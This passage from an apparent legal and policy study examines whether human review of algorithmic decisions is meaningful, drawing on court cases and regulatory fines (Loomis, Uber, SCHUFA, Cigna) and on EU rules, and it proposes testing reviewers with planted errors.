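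The burden of proof doesn't explain cases like *Grubb* or *Leopold*, where the court had evidence against the procedure, or why judges treated procedures as evidence about intent at all. Krieger and colleagues trace this partly to an assumption that discrimination is rare and irrational. In *Furnco Construction Company v. Waters* (1978), the Supreme Court said that people usually act for some reason, "especially in a business setting". A judge who believes that rational companies have formal procedures and don't discriminate can infer from a company's procedures that it didn't discriminate, even though a company with an excellent handbook can still have a biased manager.

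Deference and doctrine are also hard to separate in principle. Once courts have made a structure part of the law, a judge who relies on it is applying doctrine correctly, even though the doctrine itself reflects what employers were already doing.

The legal scholars Susan Sturm and Orly Lobel argued that courts should set general aims and reward employers for designing their own ways of meeting them, such as training and internal reporting channels. This approach depends on judges being able to tell effective structures from cosmetic ones. Krieger and colleagues regard their findings as evidence that federal courts can't or won't make that distinction. Their figures give slightly more reason for hope, because judges who examined structures rejected many of them. Their scrutiny was therefore more than a formality, though the coding can't show whether they were right.

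In both *McDowell* and *Schartz*, the court examined how the employer had applied its rule. A loan applicant who wanted a court to examine Jonas's work in the same way would need to know how often he reversed a refusal and how long he spent on each case. But the bank holds those records, and the applicant may not know that Jonas exists.

### Waldman's argument about the Federal Trade Commission

Waldman argues that the FTC, like judges, accepts structures in place of results when it oversees corporate privacy programs. Its settlement orders often require such a program without clearly defining what it must achieve, so the company's staff fill in the details. If the FTC then accepts an outside assessor's report without finding out what happens to users' data, the company has in effect set the standard for its own compliance. Waldman calls this "blind deference to corporate structures" and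 considers it reversible, and also warns that legislators may write the same structures into statutes, as some American states have done with safe harbours.

Waldman interviewed people in and around companies, so the interviews don't record how FTC officials reach decisions. The evidence on courts comes from a random sample of 1,024 opinions, with coders applying the same definition of deference to each one. Waldman has no comparable sample for the FTC, and so can't estimate how often the agency defers or whether it defers more than before.

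A comparable study of the FTC would be difficult because the agency, unlike judges, often ends an investigation without publishing detailed reasons. If its staff closed a case because a company showed an impressive privacy program, outsiders might never know. Researchers would need access to a random sample of investigations, including those that ended without a complaint, to see whether officials asked for evidence that the companies' programs worked.

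The FTC cases also differ legally from the employment cases, because a company under an FTC order must have a privacy program. An official who checks that the program exists is therefore checking part of the duty, though it would be a mistake to check nothing else. This makes the FTC a closer parallel than the courts to the authorities enforcing the AI Act, which also requires an oversight structure.

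Not all of the FTC's record supports Waldman. The agency penalized Google in 2012 for misleading Safari users even though an assessor had approved the company's privacy program. It also acted against Facebook after reports that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on up to 87 million users. An assessor had judged Facebook's privacy controls effective for a period when the company already knew about the problem. In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion to settle charges that it had violated an earlier FTC order.

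A favorable assessment did not protect either company once the misconduct was public. The assessments also seem to have done little to reveal it, which is compatible with Waldman's view that the FTC had relied on them too much.

Vague requirements also caused the agency trouble in court. In 2018 a federal appeals court threw out its order against LabMD, a medical testing laboratory, because the order required a reasonable data security program without specifying what the company had to do. The 2019 Facebook order gave more detail on how the assessor should work, requiring independent fact-gathering, sampling and testing, and barring the assessor from relying primarily on what Facebook's management said.

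## How courts and regulators have judged human review of algorithms

American judges often credited complaint procedures without examining them, and the theory of legal endogeneity predicts that courts and regulators will come to treat human reviewers the same way. A few cases decided since 2016 allow a first test. They are a small and uneven sample, since they arose under different laws and none applied the AI Act's oversight duties, but each concerned a real decision about somebody's freedom, work, credit or medical bills.

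### A risk score at a sentencing hearing

Prosecutors in Wisconsin accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. The report prepared for the sentencing judge included an assessment from COMPAS, a commercial tool that predicts reoffending. COMPAS rated Loomis a high risk on all three of its scales. The report also warned against using the scores to determine how severe a sentence is or whether an offender goes to prison.

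The judge ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's record under earlier supervision and the risk assessment. He imposed sentences totalling eleven years, including six years in confinement. Loomis asked to be resentenced. At the hearing on that request, his expert witness testified that a judge looking at the COMPAS bar charts would not know whether the tool was comparing the defendant with people in Wisconsin, New York or California. The judge denied the request, saying he had used the score to corroborate his other findings and would have imposed the same sentence without it.

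The Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016) left the sentence in place. Judges may consider a COMPAS score, the court held, but it may not be the determinative factor in deciding whether an offender can live safely in the community under supervision. The court found that the score had not been determinative here because the judge had given independent reasons. It also required any presentence report containing a COMPAS assessment to carry four warnings about accuracy:

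- The developer treats its method as a trade secret, so judges and defendants can't see how it weighs the factors.
- COMPAS compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody had yet validated it for Wisconsin.
- Some studies have questioned whether it rates a disproportionate share of minority offenders as high risk.
- Users must keep checking and adjusting such tools because populations change.

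The justices did not simply defer, since they went through the sentencing transcript, the expert's testimony and several conflicting studies of COMPAS. The sentencing judge also had the authority that Jonas lacks. But to decide whether the score had changed the sentence, they relied heavily on the judge's own account, which he gave after Loomis had challenged him. He may well have believed it, but the recruiters and lenders in the experiment in Italy and Germany mostly disregarded their model's advice, and it still changed which applicants they chose.

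Comparing many defendants with similar records but different scores would provide better evidence, because it could show whether a high score made prison more likely. Loomis had no such data, and Wisconsin law requires a defendant to prove by clear and convincing evidence that a judge relied on an improper factor.

The warnings are probably weak protection. Loomis's report contained a warning against using the score to decide on imprisonment, yet the judge cited the score when ruling out probation. Urban Milwaukee's *State High Court Rules On Crime Predictor* also raises doubt about whether judges can follow such instructions in practice. A concurring opinion in *State v. Eric L. Loomis* tried to set a firmer limit by allowing judges to consider the score but not rely on it. An appeals court would struggle to apply that distinction because a judge could write the same explanation in either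 case.

### What data protection authorities expect of a reviewer

European courts can draw on more specific guidance from the EU's data protection authorities, which have jointly explained how much human involvement keeps a decision from being "solely" automated under Article 22 of the GDPR. As Metikoš explains in *Leg het me nog één keer uit* (2023), a Dutch commentary, the involvement must be more than symbolic and must come from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. Under the guidance, the reviewer should also consider all the relevant data. An organization can't escape Article 22 by having an employee routinely apply automatically generated profiles without influencing the results. Jonas might be competent enough to meet this standard, but he would not meet its requirements on authority and data.

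The Dutch data protection authority went further in draft guidance opened for consultation in March 2025. According to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026), the draft requires reviewers to have genuine authority to overrule an algorithm and to use it when a case warrants it. A company can appear to meet the first requirement through a job description. To check the second, an inspector has to find cases the algorithm got wrong and see what the reviewer did, which is close to the outcome test.

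In its earlier guidance on AI, the UK Information Commissioner's Office expected reviewers to weigh the system's recommendation, consider other factors and be able to go against it. If reviewers routinely agreed with the system and couldn't show that they had genuinely assessed its output, their decisions might count as solely automated. The office wrote this before the UK replaced its version of Article 22, and its 2026 consultation covers guidance on the new law.

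This kind of guidance doesn't bind a court. Its practical value depends on how a judge responds when a company with written review protocols says that its staff made the decision.

### Uber's risk team

Uber made that argument after closing the accounts of four drivers for alleged fraud. In its messages, Uber gave three of them no details of the alleged fraud. The drivers argued that software had made the decisions. According to *Uber judgment*, an account of the case by the law firm BDK Advokati, Uber said that software first searched for signs of fraud using dozens of rules, then two members of an operational risk team made the final decision. Uber said its internal protocols required these employees to analyze other facts and circumstances before they confirmed or ruled out fraud.

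Uber had also relied on this team at first instance (EU Law Analysis, 2021), and the Amsterdam District Court accepted that the decisions were not solely automated. On 4 April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal reached the opposite conclusion for three of the four drivers. It found that Uber had not shown the team's work in Kraków to be much more than "a purely symbolic act", in the words of WageIndicator's summary of the ruling, *April 2023*. The court had no examples or figures of cases where the team had talked to a blocked driver before deciding whether to close the account permanently.

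The remaining driver lost on this point because Uber had interviewed that driver before closing the account. The court thought this made real human intervention sufficiently plausible.

The appeal ruling counts against the prediction that courts will defer to companies' review procedures. Uber had a team, a division of labor and written rules for reviewing cases, roughly what Jonas's bank has, but the judges wanted to know what the team had actually done. Uber might have won if it had shown, for instance, that its staff restored 150 of every 1,000 accounts the software flagged, and why. Jonas's bank could show only that its reviewers had never overruled the software.

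But given how the court treated the interview, a company could respond with little effort by telephoning every driver for two minutes and then confirming what the software had found. An interview shows that a person took part, but not that the driver's answers could have changed the result. Unless a later court asks how often interviews led the company to keep an account open, companies could turn the interview into another formality.

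The drivers had gone to court partly to learn how Uber's software reached its conclusions. Metikoš criticizes the court for limiting the right to this information to solely automated decisions. Under that reading, a company with a nominal reviewer can refuse to explain its algorithm by claiming that a human decides, and the affected person then lacks information that could help show that the review is nominal. The Amsterdam judges avoided this problem in the Uber case because they expected the company to prove that its review was real. Metikoš prefers the approach of Austria's data protection authority, which in 2020 granted a request for such information even though the decision was not fully automated.

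Uber also argued that disclosure would reveal trade secrets. The court ruled that this did not justify withholding everything. The Wisconsin court, by contrast, had let the maker of COMPAS keep its method secret but required a warning about it. A district court later found that Uber had failed to comply with the disclosure order for two drivers and had to pay €584,000 in penalties, according to *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply*, a statement by the drivers' union ADCU.

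### When the score is already the decision

In the Uber case, one company ran both the software and the review, but in consumer lending a credit agency often calculates a score and a bank decides what to do with it. An applicant whom a bank had refused credit wanted to know how SCHUFA, a large German credit agency, had arrived at the score. SCHUFA argued that it made no decisions about anyone because banks decided how to use its scores, and the dispute reached the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU).

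In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA ruling, the CJEU held that calculating a credit score can itself be an automated decision under Article 22 if a third party "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to enter into a contract. The court reasoned that the law would otherwise have a gap, because SCHUFA could describe its score as mere preparation and only the bank's act would count as a decision. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* quotes the court's warning that companies could get around Article 22 in this way.

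As Verfassungsblog (2023) explains, the court relied on the referring German court's report that an insufficient score led to refusal "in almost all cases". It did not itself investigate how bank employees work. The Amsterdam judges asked what the staff did, while the SCHUFA ruling depends on how closely the final decisions follow the score. A regulator can check how closely they match from records, without interviewing anybody or judging what a reviewer was thinking.

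The records can mislead, though, because someone who carefully reviews an accurate system will usually agree with it. Jonas confirms all 1,000 of the refusals his system recommends, and Petra confirms 950. An insufficient score leads to refusal "in almost all cases" at both banks, so a regulator who looked only at the rate might conclude that both draw strongly on the score. The regulator would still have to examine some of Petra's confirmations to find out whether she reached them independently.

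The CJEU sent the case back to the administrative court in Wiesbaden to decide whether a German exemption made SCHUFA's scoring lawful, according to the law firm Michalsons. PPC Land reports that Austria's data protection authority found automated credit indicators unlawful under Article 22 in September 2025, and that in November 2025 a German court ordered SCHUFA to explain individual scores. In August 2026 a Berlin court upheld an order against a solar company that ran automated credit checks before visiting customers' homes.

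### A fine for having no reviewer

By far the largest penalty for automated decisions also concerns Uber. On 21 August 2026 the Dutch authority announced a fine of €824.99 million for decisions about drivers between 2018 and 2022. Software had temporarily blocked drivers flagged for suspected fraud, and blocked others temporarily or permanently for low customer ratings. The fine also covers Uber's failure to tell drivers enough about these decisions, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*.

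In this decision, the authority based its finding on a "complete absence of human intervention", according to *Automated decisions* (2026) by CNIL, the French regulator. The authority had no reviewer whose time, information or powers it could assess, so the decision does not show how it would treat a reviewer in name only.

Uber has appealed. In Sterling's Reuters report *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, the company denies ever automating permanent deactivations. It also says fraud suspensions were usually brief and only 126 drivers in Europe lost their accounts over low ratings in 2021.

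The size of the fine could still affect how carefully companies decide to review. The fine is about 1.85 per cent of Uber's worldwide turnover in 2025, and the GDPR allows up to 4 per cent. For the retail chain in Germany, careful review cost $27,500 a year more in wages than nominal review. If the chain had a turnover of $1 billion and faced a fine of 1.85 per cent, or $18.5 million, careful review would be cheaper than nominal review once the yearly chance of getting caught exceeded 0.15 per cent, instead of 5.5 per cent.

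Companies have reasons to discount that threat. The fine came six years after a French human rights organization complained on the drivers' behalf in 2020. According to a May 2026 analysis cited by PPC Land, courts had annulled, or companies were contesting, close to 40 per cent of the €7.1 billion in GDPR fines announced by then. And a company that responds by adding a reviewer can't learn from this decision how much that reviewer has to do.

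A new Dutch lawsuit may not settle that question either. WIE International's *Uittreksel van een dagvaarding in een collectieve actie*, which summarises a Dutch foundation's collective claim, accuses Uber of setting drivers' pay and allocating trips without human involvement. If the court agrees that no human was involved, it too will have no reviewer to assess.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as a list of conditions under which organizations may automate decisions. An organization that met them could automate a decision even if a human could have made it. Like the UK reform, the change would give organizations less reason to appoint a nominal reviewer.

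### Cigna's doctors

The best-known allegation of nominal review concerns the American health insurer Cigna. In March 2023 Rucker, Miller and Armstrong reported in *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims* (2023) that Cigna's doctors rejected claims without opening the patients' files. Software called PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis", checked whether Cigna would pay for the treatment given the patient's diagnosis. If not, a company doctor signed the refusal. "We literally click and submit," a former Cigna doctor told the reporters.

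Internal documents showed that Cigna's doctors had refused more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. The doctors may not have looked at every claim, since someone who signs a batch of 50 refusals in one minute without looking at any of them also averages 1.2 seconds each.

Cigna replied that the reporting mischaracterized a simple tool. It said that PxDx did not use AI, checked the codes on common, low-cost procedures, and helped pay doctors faster. The review took place after treatment, so in Cigna's view it denied nobody care, and doctors could correct a code or appeal.

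This answer is partly persuasive. If a claim carries a code that the policy clearly doesn't cover, a doctor may have little to add, and software can compare two codes more reliably than a tired person. But a patient who has already had the treatment may have to pay for it. The answer also doesn't show that a doctor exercised any judgment. If comparing the codes needs no medical judgment, Cigna could argue that the law shouldn't require a doctor's review, but that wouldn't show that a review took place.

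Patients sued Cigna in a federal court in California in July 2023, alleging that it used the algorithm to reject hundreds of thousands of claims without the individual examination that California law requires. The judge later dismissed part of the case but let the patients file a fourth amended complaint, as Hilton reports in *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*. The insurance broker NFP told employers that the court had allowed the litigation to proceed.

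In August 2026, the patients and Cigna were still asking the judge to extend deadlines (*Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines*, 2026). More than three years after the patients sued, the case had produced no judgment on whether signing a batch of refusals counts as a doctor's review. It therefore doesn't show a court either deferring to human review or scrutinizing it, although commentators often cite the 1.2 seconds as if a court had condemned them.

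### Who had to prove what

These cases turned less on how strictly the law described human review than on where the evidence about it came from.

| Case | Main source of evidence about the human's role | How far the inquiry went |
|---|---|---|
| Loomis | The sentencing judge's statements at two hearings | Whether the judge had reasons besides the score |
| Uber, 2023 ruling | Uber, which could not give examples or figures | Whether the review was more than symbolic |
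| SCHUFA | The German court's description of bank practice | How closely lenders follow the score |
| Uber, 2026 fine | The authority's investigation of drivers' complaints | Whether anybody took part |
| Cigna | Internal documents and former employees | No judgment yet on the adequacy of review |

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal looked most closely at how reviewers worked, but it didn't need to know much about Uber's risk team because it expected Uber to prove that the review was real, and Uber failed to do so. Loomis, however, had to prove that the judge had misused the score, and he couldn't examine the judge's reasoning or the software. American employees who alleged intentional discrimination were in a similar position.

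If an organization has to prove that its human review was meaningful, a court can reject nominal review even when the affected person knows almost nothing about it. The AI Act's oversight articles don't specify who bears that burden in a private dispute. Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of the system's role in certain high-risk decisions. A loan applicant could use it to learn that a score contributed to her refusal, but it doesn't expressly entitle her to learn that the reviewer spent one minute on her case.

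Other EU legislation will help only some claimants. Bauer notes that the revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must put into national law by 9 December 2026, includes duties to disclose evidence. It also lets courts presume a defect when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. But the directive covers harm such as injury and property damage, so it offers little to someone wrongly refused a loan. A proposed AI Liability Directive would have addressed evidence in a wider range of AI cases, but the Commission dropped it in February 2025.

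No court or authority applied the outcome test by comparing the reviewers' decisions with those the software would have made alone, or asked how many errors the reviewers had caught. The laws at issue did not require that comparison. Emil, who reads every file but reverses refusals no more accurately than chance, would probably have satisfied the Amsterdam judges.

### The reviews that nobody challenges

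Each of these cases also needed someone who knew an algorithm was involved and had the means to complain. Uber's drivers noticed at once when they lost their accounts, and they had a union. The French human rights organization took up the complaints of 171 drivers, which led to Dutch fines in 2023, 2024 and 2026. The public learned how Cigna's doctors worked because former employees talked to reporters. A refused loan applicant normally has no union, no leaked documents and no reason to suspect that the person who signed the letter never opened her file. In a survey the Dutch authority published in April 2026, nearly two in five residents did not know they had a right to human intervention.

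The published decisions can therefore make enforcement look stricter than it is. Suppose that 1,000 organizations have human reviewers and that half of the reviewers are nominal. In one year, people challenge ten of the nominal reviewers and two of the careful ones, and the authorities correctly reject the ten and accept the two. The decisions would show that authorities rejected ten of twelve reviews, but those ten represent only 2 per cent of the 500 organizations with nominal reviewers. At that chance of getting caught, a recruiter who reviewed in name only was the retail chain's cheapest option in California.

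Regulators can bring cases without waiting for a complaint, but they have limited staff. The Dutch authority imposed fines in 0.03 per cent of its cases from 2018 to 2023, according to statistics cited by PPC Land. Some of the rest may have ended with a warning or an agreed change, and many had nothing to do with algorithms, so the figure doesn't measure how often nominal human review goes unpunished.

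Selection can also hide how strict authorities are. A company that expects to lose has a reason to settle, as American employers do when a case might set a bad precedent, or to improve its review before anyone rules on it. Those cases produce no ruling either. Without a random sample of human-reviewed decisions, including ones that nobody disputed, we can't tell from the rulings which effect is larger.

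## What makes an oversight duty change decisions

Regulators can learn little from rulings about the reviews that nobody challenges. To improve those reviews, they need to know why organizations carry out formal commitments when no lawsuit forces them to. Researchers have studied this in air pollution, factory management and public budgeting.

### When organizations follow through

Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, tested when an organization's formal commitment to regulate itself led to better compliance. They used data from 1993 to 2003 on a sample of American industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act, the main federal law on air pollution.

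Organizations were more likely to follow through on their commitments when regulators closely watched them and their competitors, and when they had committed without an explicit threat of sanctions. Short and Toffel attribute both results to motivation, since enforcement can strengthen or weaken managers' own sense that they ought to comply. A company that commits only to escape a particular penalty may lose interest once the danger has passed. But sincere companies are probably also more likely to volunteer, which could partly explain why companies that weren't threatened followed through more often.

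Organizations with a poor record were significantly less likely to follow through. Short and Toffel therefore conclude that self-regulation can't replace ordinary enforcement backed by penalties. This suggests that a voluntary code would improve human oversight most at banks that already review refusals carefully and least at Jonas's bank.

The study is a limited guide to oversight of loan decisions. Regulators don't choose at random which facilities to watch, so the closely watched ones may differ from the rest in other ways. Inspectors can also measure a chimney's emissions, but a mistaken loan refusal looks the same as a correct one.

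Customers can do some of the monitoring too. *Firm Self-Regulation Through International Certifiable Standards* (Christmann and Taylor, 2005) studied companies in China certified to standards from ISO, the international standards organization. How far the companies chose to comply with those standards depended on what customers wanted, how closely customers monitored them, what sanctions they expected from customers, and their own capabilities. Jonas's bank is a customer of its software provider, so it could demand proof that reviewers can catch errors on the provider's screen. The people the bank refuses can't monitor it in the same way.

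An organization's own staff can also turn a formal commitment into practice. András Tilcsik's *From Ritual to Reality* (2010) followed a government agency in a post-Communist country that adopted a formal budgeting procedure largely for show and kept allocating money in other ways. The agency hired people who believed in the procedure to run it, and as their influence grew, the agency began to follow it. One agency's history can't show how often this happens, but it fits the finding from American workplaces that programs worked better when somebody was in charge of them. A lone reviewer with a processing target is less likely to gain that kind of influence than a growing department.

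### Checklists and tests

Close surveillance does little good if inspectors check the wrong things. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares two ways of checking compliance with Article 14. An auditor can use a checklist, asking whether the overseer has had adequate training, knows about over-reliance on AI and has a stop button. Alternatively, researchers can have overseers monitor the system for a set time and record whether they notice bad outputs, step in when necessary and overrule the outputs they should.

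A checklist is quick to complete, and Jonas's bank would pass one with those three questions. The auditor could add others, such as what skills a reviewer needs or how long a shift may last, but Langer and colleagues point out that such a list has no natural end. It also doesn't specify how often to repeat the check.

Empirical testing shows whether oversight works, and it can compare designs, for example by giving two groups of reviewers different explanations of the same score. It requires people trained in psychology or human–computer interaction, and often several studies before the results are reliable. Findings from a loan desk may not apply to a hospital, and a software update or a change of staff may require a new test.

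Both methods have trouble with fairness, because no single decision can satisfy all the ways people define it. But without a concrete standard, small companies that lack a compliance department may avoid AI because they can't tell what the law expects, while a company that has already set up its oversight can justify almost any arrangement as the best one possible.

Langer and colleagues suggest combining the two methods, for instance by testing when a checklist gives unclear results. That would save money, but it would miss the organizations that comply only symbolically. Jonas's bank gives clear answers to a checklist, so it would never be tested. An authority would do better to test some organizations at random, including those with complete files.

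The AI Act may already give authorities a legal basis for checking the results of oversight measures. Laux and Ruschemeier favor a strict reading of Article 14, under which authorities should check whether a warning about automation bias made reviewers aware of the bias. No court has ruled on this reading.

### Two reviewers with the same override rate

The override rate is the easiest result to measure, since a bank can calculate it from its records. Suppose better software leaves only 40 wrong refusals in every 1,000. Petra catches 24 of them and wrongly overturns 10 of the other 960. Emil also overturns 34 refusals, but he picks them at random, so he can expect to catch only one or two wrong ones.

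| | Petra | Emil |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong refusals overturned, of 40 | 24 | 1 or 2 |
| Sound refusals overturned, of 960 | 10 | 32 or 33 |
| Override rate | 3.4% | 3.4% |
| Errors after review, compared with 40 before | 26 | About 71 |

The bank can fill in only the override rate. To find out more, it can add test applications to the reviewers' queue, each with a known error, such as a debt that belongs to someone else. Airports test baggage screeners similarly, by inserting images of weapons into X-rays of real bags.

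If the bank plants 20 such errors, Petra should catch about 12. Emil has an 85 per cent chance of catching none or one, and less than a 1 per cent chance of catching four or more. But 20 cases are too few for finer comparisons. Petra could easily score anywhere from 8 to 16 by chance, so the bank couldn't reliably tell her from a colleague who catches half of all errors.

The bank must also plant sound refusals, because otherwise a reviewer could get a perfect score by overturning anything that looked like a test. Petra overturns about 1 per cent of sound refusals. Measuring a rate that low takes several hundred cases, which the bank could draw from old files.

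With both results, the bank can estimate how often its software is wrong. Petra's reversals consist of the errors she catches and the sound refusals she overturns by mistake, which gives this formula:

share of refusals that are wrong = (override rate − false reversal rate) ÷ (catch rate − false reversal rate)

For Petra, this is (3.4 − 1.04) ÷ (60 − 1.04), or 4 per cent, which is the true figure. Emil overturns 3.4 per cent of refusals whether they are wrong or sound, so the formula divides zero by zero and his reversals provide no information about the software.

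This estimate assumes that planted errors are as hard to find as real ones. If Petra catches 60 per cent of the planted errors but only 40 per cent of the real ones, an override rate of 3.4 per cent means that about 61 refusals in 1,000 are wrong, rather than the estimated 40. The bank would then underestimate both how many mistakes its software makes and how many of them she misses.

A basic test is not very expensive. Petra would need less than seven hours to review 20 files with planted errors at twenty minutes each, which costs about €333 at €50 an hour. If each file takes two hours to prepare, that adds €2,000. The high costs that Langer and colleagues describe come mostly from finding out why reviewers miss errors and which design would help. An authority that only wants to know whether its reviewers catch any errors can start with the cheaper test.

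### How a bank could game the test

A bank that prepares its own test files can make the planted errors obvious. It can warn the team, suspend the processing target for a week, or send the planted files to its best reviewer. If the result is still poor, it can repeat the test and report only the best score. Reviewers may also learn to recognize planted files by small oddities, such as a missing branch code, and read only those carefully while confirming the rest.

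An outside body could prevent much of this by writing the cases, choosing the dates and publishing every result. It could base the cases on errors that customers reported and the bank later corrected. It should also compare the time reviewers spend on planted and ordinary files. If Jonas takes fifteen minutes over each planted file and one minute over the others, his score shows that he can catch errors but not that he normally does.

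Even a test run in good faith can mislead. Petra sometimes phones applicants, so unless the tester arranges for somebody to answer for an invented applicant, the test would penalize the reviewer who investigates most thoroughly. Planted cases also cover only the kinds of error that the tester has thought of, so a bank could train its staff to find exactly those. The tester must remove each case before it affects a real decision or a credit record.

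### More time and protection for reviewers

Testing would show that Jonas catches almost nothing, but it wouldn't give him more than one minute per case or the power to grant a loan. The direct remedy is to give him the same time, information and authority as Petra, and to stop counting his disagreements against the team's target. Legislators could also copy the protection from retaliation that the EU gives overseers on work platforms.

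Reviewing 20,000 refusals a year at twenty minutes each would take 6,667 hours, the work of about four full-time employees, compared with 333 hours at Jonas's pace of one minute each. A bank could save time by sending only borderline refusals for full review. If 6,000 refusals got twenty minutes and the rest got one, the total would fall to about 2,233 hours. But a debt belonging to somebody else can make a good applicant look like a clear refusal, so the bank would also need to send a random selection of the clear refusals for full review.

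More time and authority also wouldn't help Emil, who already has both. Laux and Ruschemeier mention measures aimed at reviewers, such as testing candidates for bias before appointing them and building more diverse teams. They also describe proposals to reduce racial and gender bias in American courts, which include simplifying the task and recording decisions, which could reveal a pattern. These measures might help, but automation bias is mainly a problem of attention, so what works against prejudice may not work against it.

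### Green's proposal to require evidence first

Green's proposal for governments, called institutional oversight, puts the burden on the agency that wants to use an algorithm instead of on the person who reviews its outputs. The agency would have to write a report justifying the algorithm before using it in important decisions, and the public or an elected body would have to approve the report.

The report first addresses whether the agency should use an algorithm at all. Green would ban some uses, such as predictive policing, because greater accuracy or better review wouldn't make them just. For other uses, the answer depends on how much individual judgment the decision requires and how trustworthy the algorithm is.

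| | Little need for individual judgment | Great need for individual judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Less trustworthy algorithm | People decide, unless rigorous research shows that the algorithm helps | People decide alone |
| Trustworthy algorithm | The algorithm decides most or all cases | People decide, unless rigorous research shows that the algorithm helps |

Under Green's proposal, an agency that wants people to work with an algorithm must first show by experiment that this improves decisions. Green would first test members of the public, whom researchers can recruit online quickly and cheaply, and then the staff who will do the job. After adopting the algorithm, the agency would keep monitoring the staff, for example by checking whether they override it more often for one racial group than another. Green found no existing policy that required testing people and algorithms together before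 use.

Green points to Cambridge, Massachusetts, as an example of public approval. Under a 2018 ordinance, city departments need the City Council's permission to use surveillance technology. They must publish a report on the technology's uses and effects, which the council discusses at a public meeting before voting. State and federal agencies could instead publish a proposal, invite comments and explain how they responded, as they already do for new regulations.

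Requiring an agency to find out whether reviewers like Emil improve decisions before relying on them would address his failure better than any rule about his working conditions. It would also make it harder for officials to blame the reviewer later for a system they chose.

The main objection is delay. If an algorithm would make fewer mistakes than the agency's staff, people suffer from the staff's extra mistakes while the agency runs experiments and waits for a vote. Elected councils may also lack the expertise to notice a badly designed study. The written report could itself become a compliance structure, with consultants producing favorable reports to order. Requiring the agency to publish its raw test results would make that harder.

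Green's proposal covers governments, and a private bank has no city council to approve its systems, but a financial supervisor could demand the experimental evidence before the bank used a new one. By Green's criteria, a loan desk with a very accurate score might need less case-by-case review, since predicting repayment leaves less room for personal judgment than deciding whether to take a child into care. The bank would still have to provide the oversight that Article 14 requires, but a supervisor who looked for patterns across many decisions might oversee the system better than an additional person signing off on each refusal.

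### Planning for unreliable overseers and deferential regulators

Johann Laux's article *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* (2023) assumes that overseers may be incompetent or have bad incentives. It borrows safeguards that democracies use against their officials, including duties to give reasons, limited terms of office, collective decisions and accountability to outsiders. This would suit a bank where nobody checks whether its overseers do the job well.

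At a loan desk, a collective decision could mean that two people review the same refusal separately. If each catches 60 per cent of errors and their misses are independent, together they catch 84 per cent. If a misleading score causes both to miss the same errors, the second reviewer doubles the wages without catching any more. Two reviewers may also wrongly overturn more refusals than one would. Limited terms have a drawback too, because they replace experienced reviewers, and experienced radiologists resisted wrong advice better than beginners did.

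Waldman focuses more on the law and the regulator. Waldman's proposed privacy reforms cover statutes, official rules and guidance, the Federal Trade Commission, individuals' power to protect themselves, and the compliance profession. They would keep compliance professionals but stop companies from substituting procedure for protecting people.

Clearer guidance on AI oversight would give companies less freedom to define "authority" and "support" for themselves. The guidance would have to specify results or real powers, because companies would respond to a precise rule about paperwork by producing more of it. Without new legislation, the European Commission could state in its guidelines that a reviewer who can't change a refusal lacks authority under Article 26. Requiring reviewers to catch a set share of errors would be harder to justify, because the right share depends on how hard the errors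 are to find and how much harm they do. Companies would also tend to design their tests around whatever figure the Commission chose.

### A promise to pay when review fails

Bauer argues that a human's ability to take over from an AI system doesn't show in the system's output and fades when the system works well. Regulators and customers mostly see that people have been appointed and trained. Bauer looks for a remedy in contracts, where a company that sells AI-assisted work with human backup could prove its confidence by promising to pay the customer if the work fails. A company with nominal reviewers would find that promise much more expensive to keep.

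The promised payment has to exceed the loss, because customers can't prove every failure. If a failure costs €10,000 and the customer can prove it 40 per cent of the time, a promised payment of €25,000 covers the loss on average. Proof becomes harder when the customer checks the work with a tool built on the same AI model that produced it, since the tool may make the same mistake.

The seller must also have enough money to pay. Insurers' exclusions for generative AI, dating from January 2026, may leave some sellers with only their own funds. A court must also be willing to enforce the promise, and some legal systems limit such payments to roughly the actual loss. English courts allow more if the clause protects a legitimate interest and is not out of all proportion to it. Bauer knows of no court that has recognized keeping human backup as such an interest.

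Bauer's conclusions come from a mathematical model with assumed values, so they don't show that buyers and sellers would behave this way. The remedy also mainly protects the company that buys the service. If Jonas's bank bought its credit reviews from an outside firm, the bank would receive the payment when a review failed. The applicant would be paid only if the contract said so.

### Penalties under the AI Act and who can start a case

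Without such a contract, the cost of failing at oversight depends on public enforcement. Article 99 of the AI Act sets a maximum fine of €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for breaches of the main duties of providers and deployers. For small and medium-sized companies, the maximum is the lower amount. As Laux and Ruschemeier explain, a provider that does not enable overseers to be aware of automation bias can be fined under this article, because Article 16 obliges it to meet the requirements for high-risk systems. A deployer that assigns oversight to someone without authority breaches Article 26 and faces the same maximum fine.

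National authorities impose the fines, and each member state decides how far the fines apply to its public bodies. A job centre whose reviewers oversee the AI in name only might therefore face no fine in one country and a large one in another.

| Who can act | How | What can follow |
|---|---|---|
| Market surveillance authority, usually the financial supervisor for a bank's credit scoring | On its own initiative or after a complaint | Orders to correct or withdraw a system, and fines |
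| Anyone with grounds to believe that somebody has breached the Act | Complaint to the authority | The authority must take the complaint into account, but the Act doesn't guarantee a decision |
| Public bodies that protect fundamental rights | Request for documentation | They can ask the authority to organize a test of the system |
| Approved consumer organizations | Court action on behalf of consumers | An order to stop the breach, or compensation where the law provides for it |

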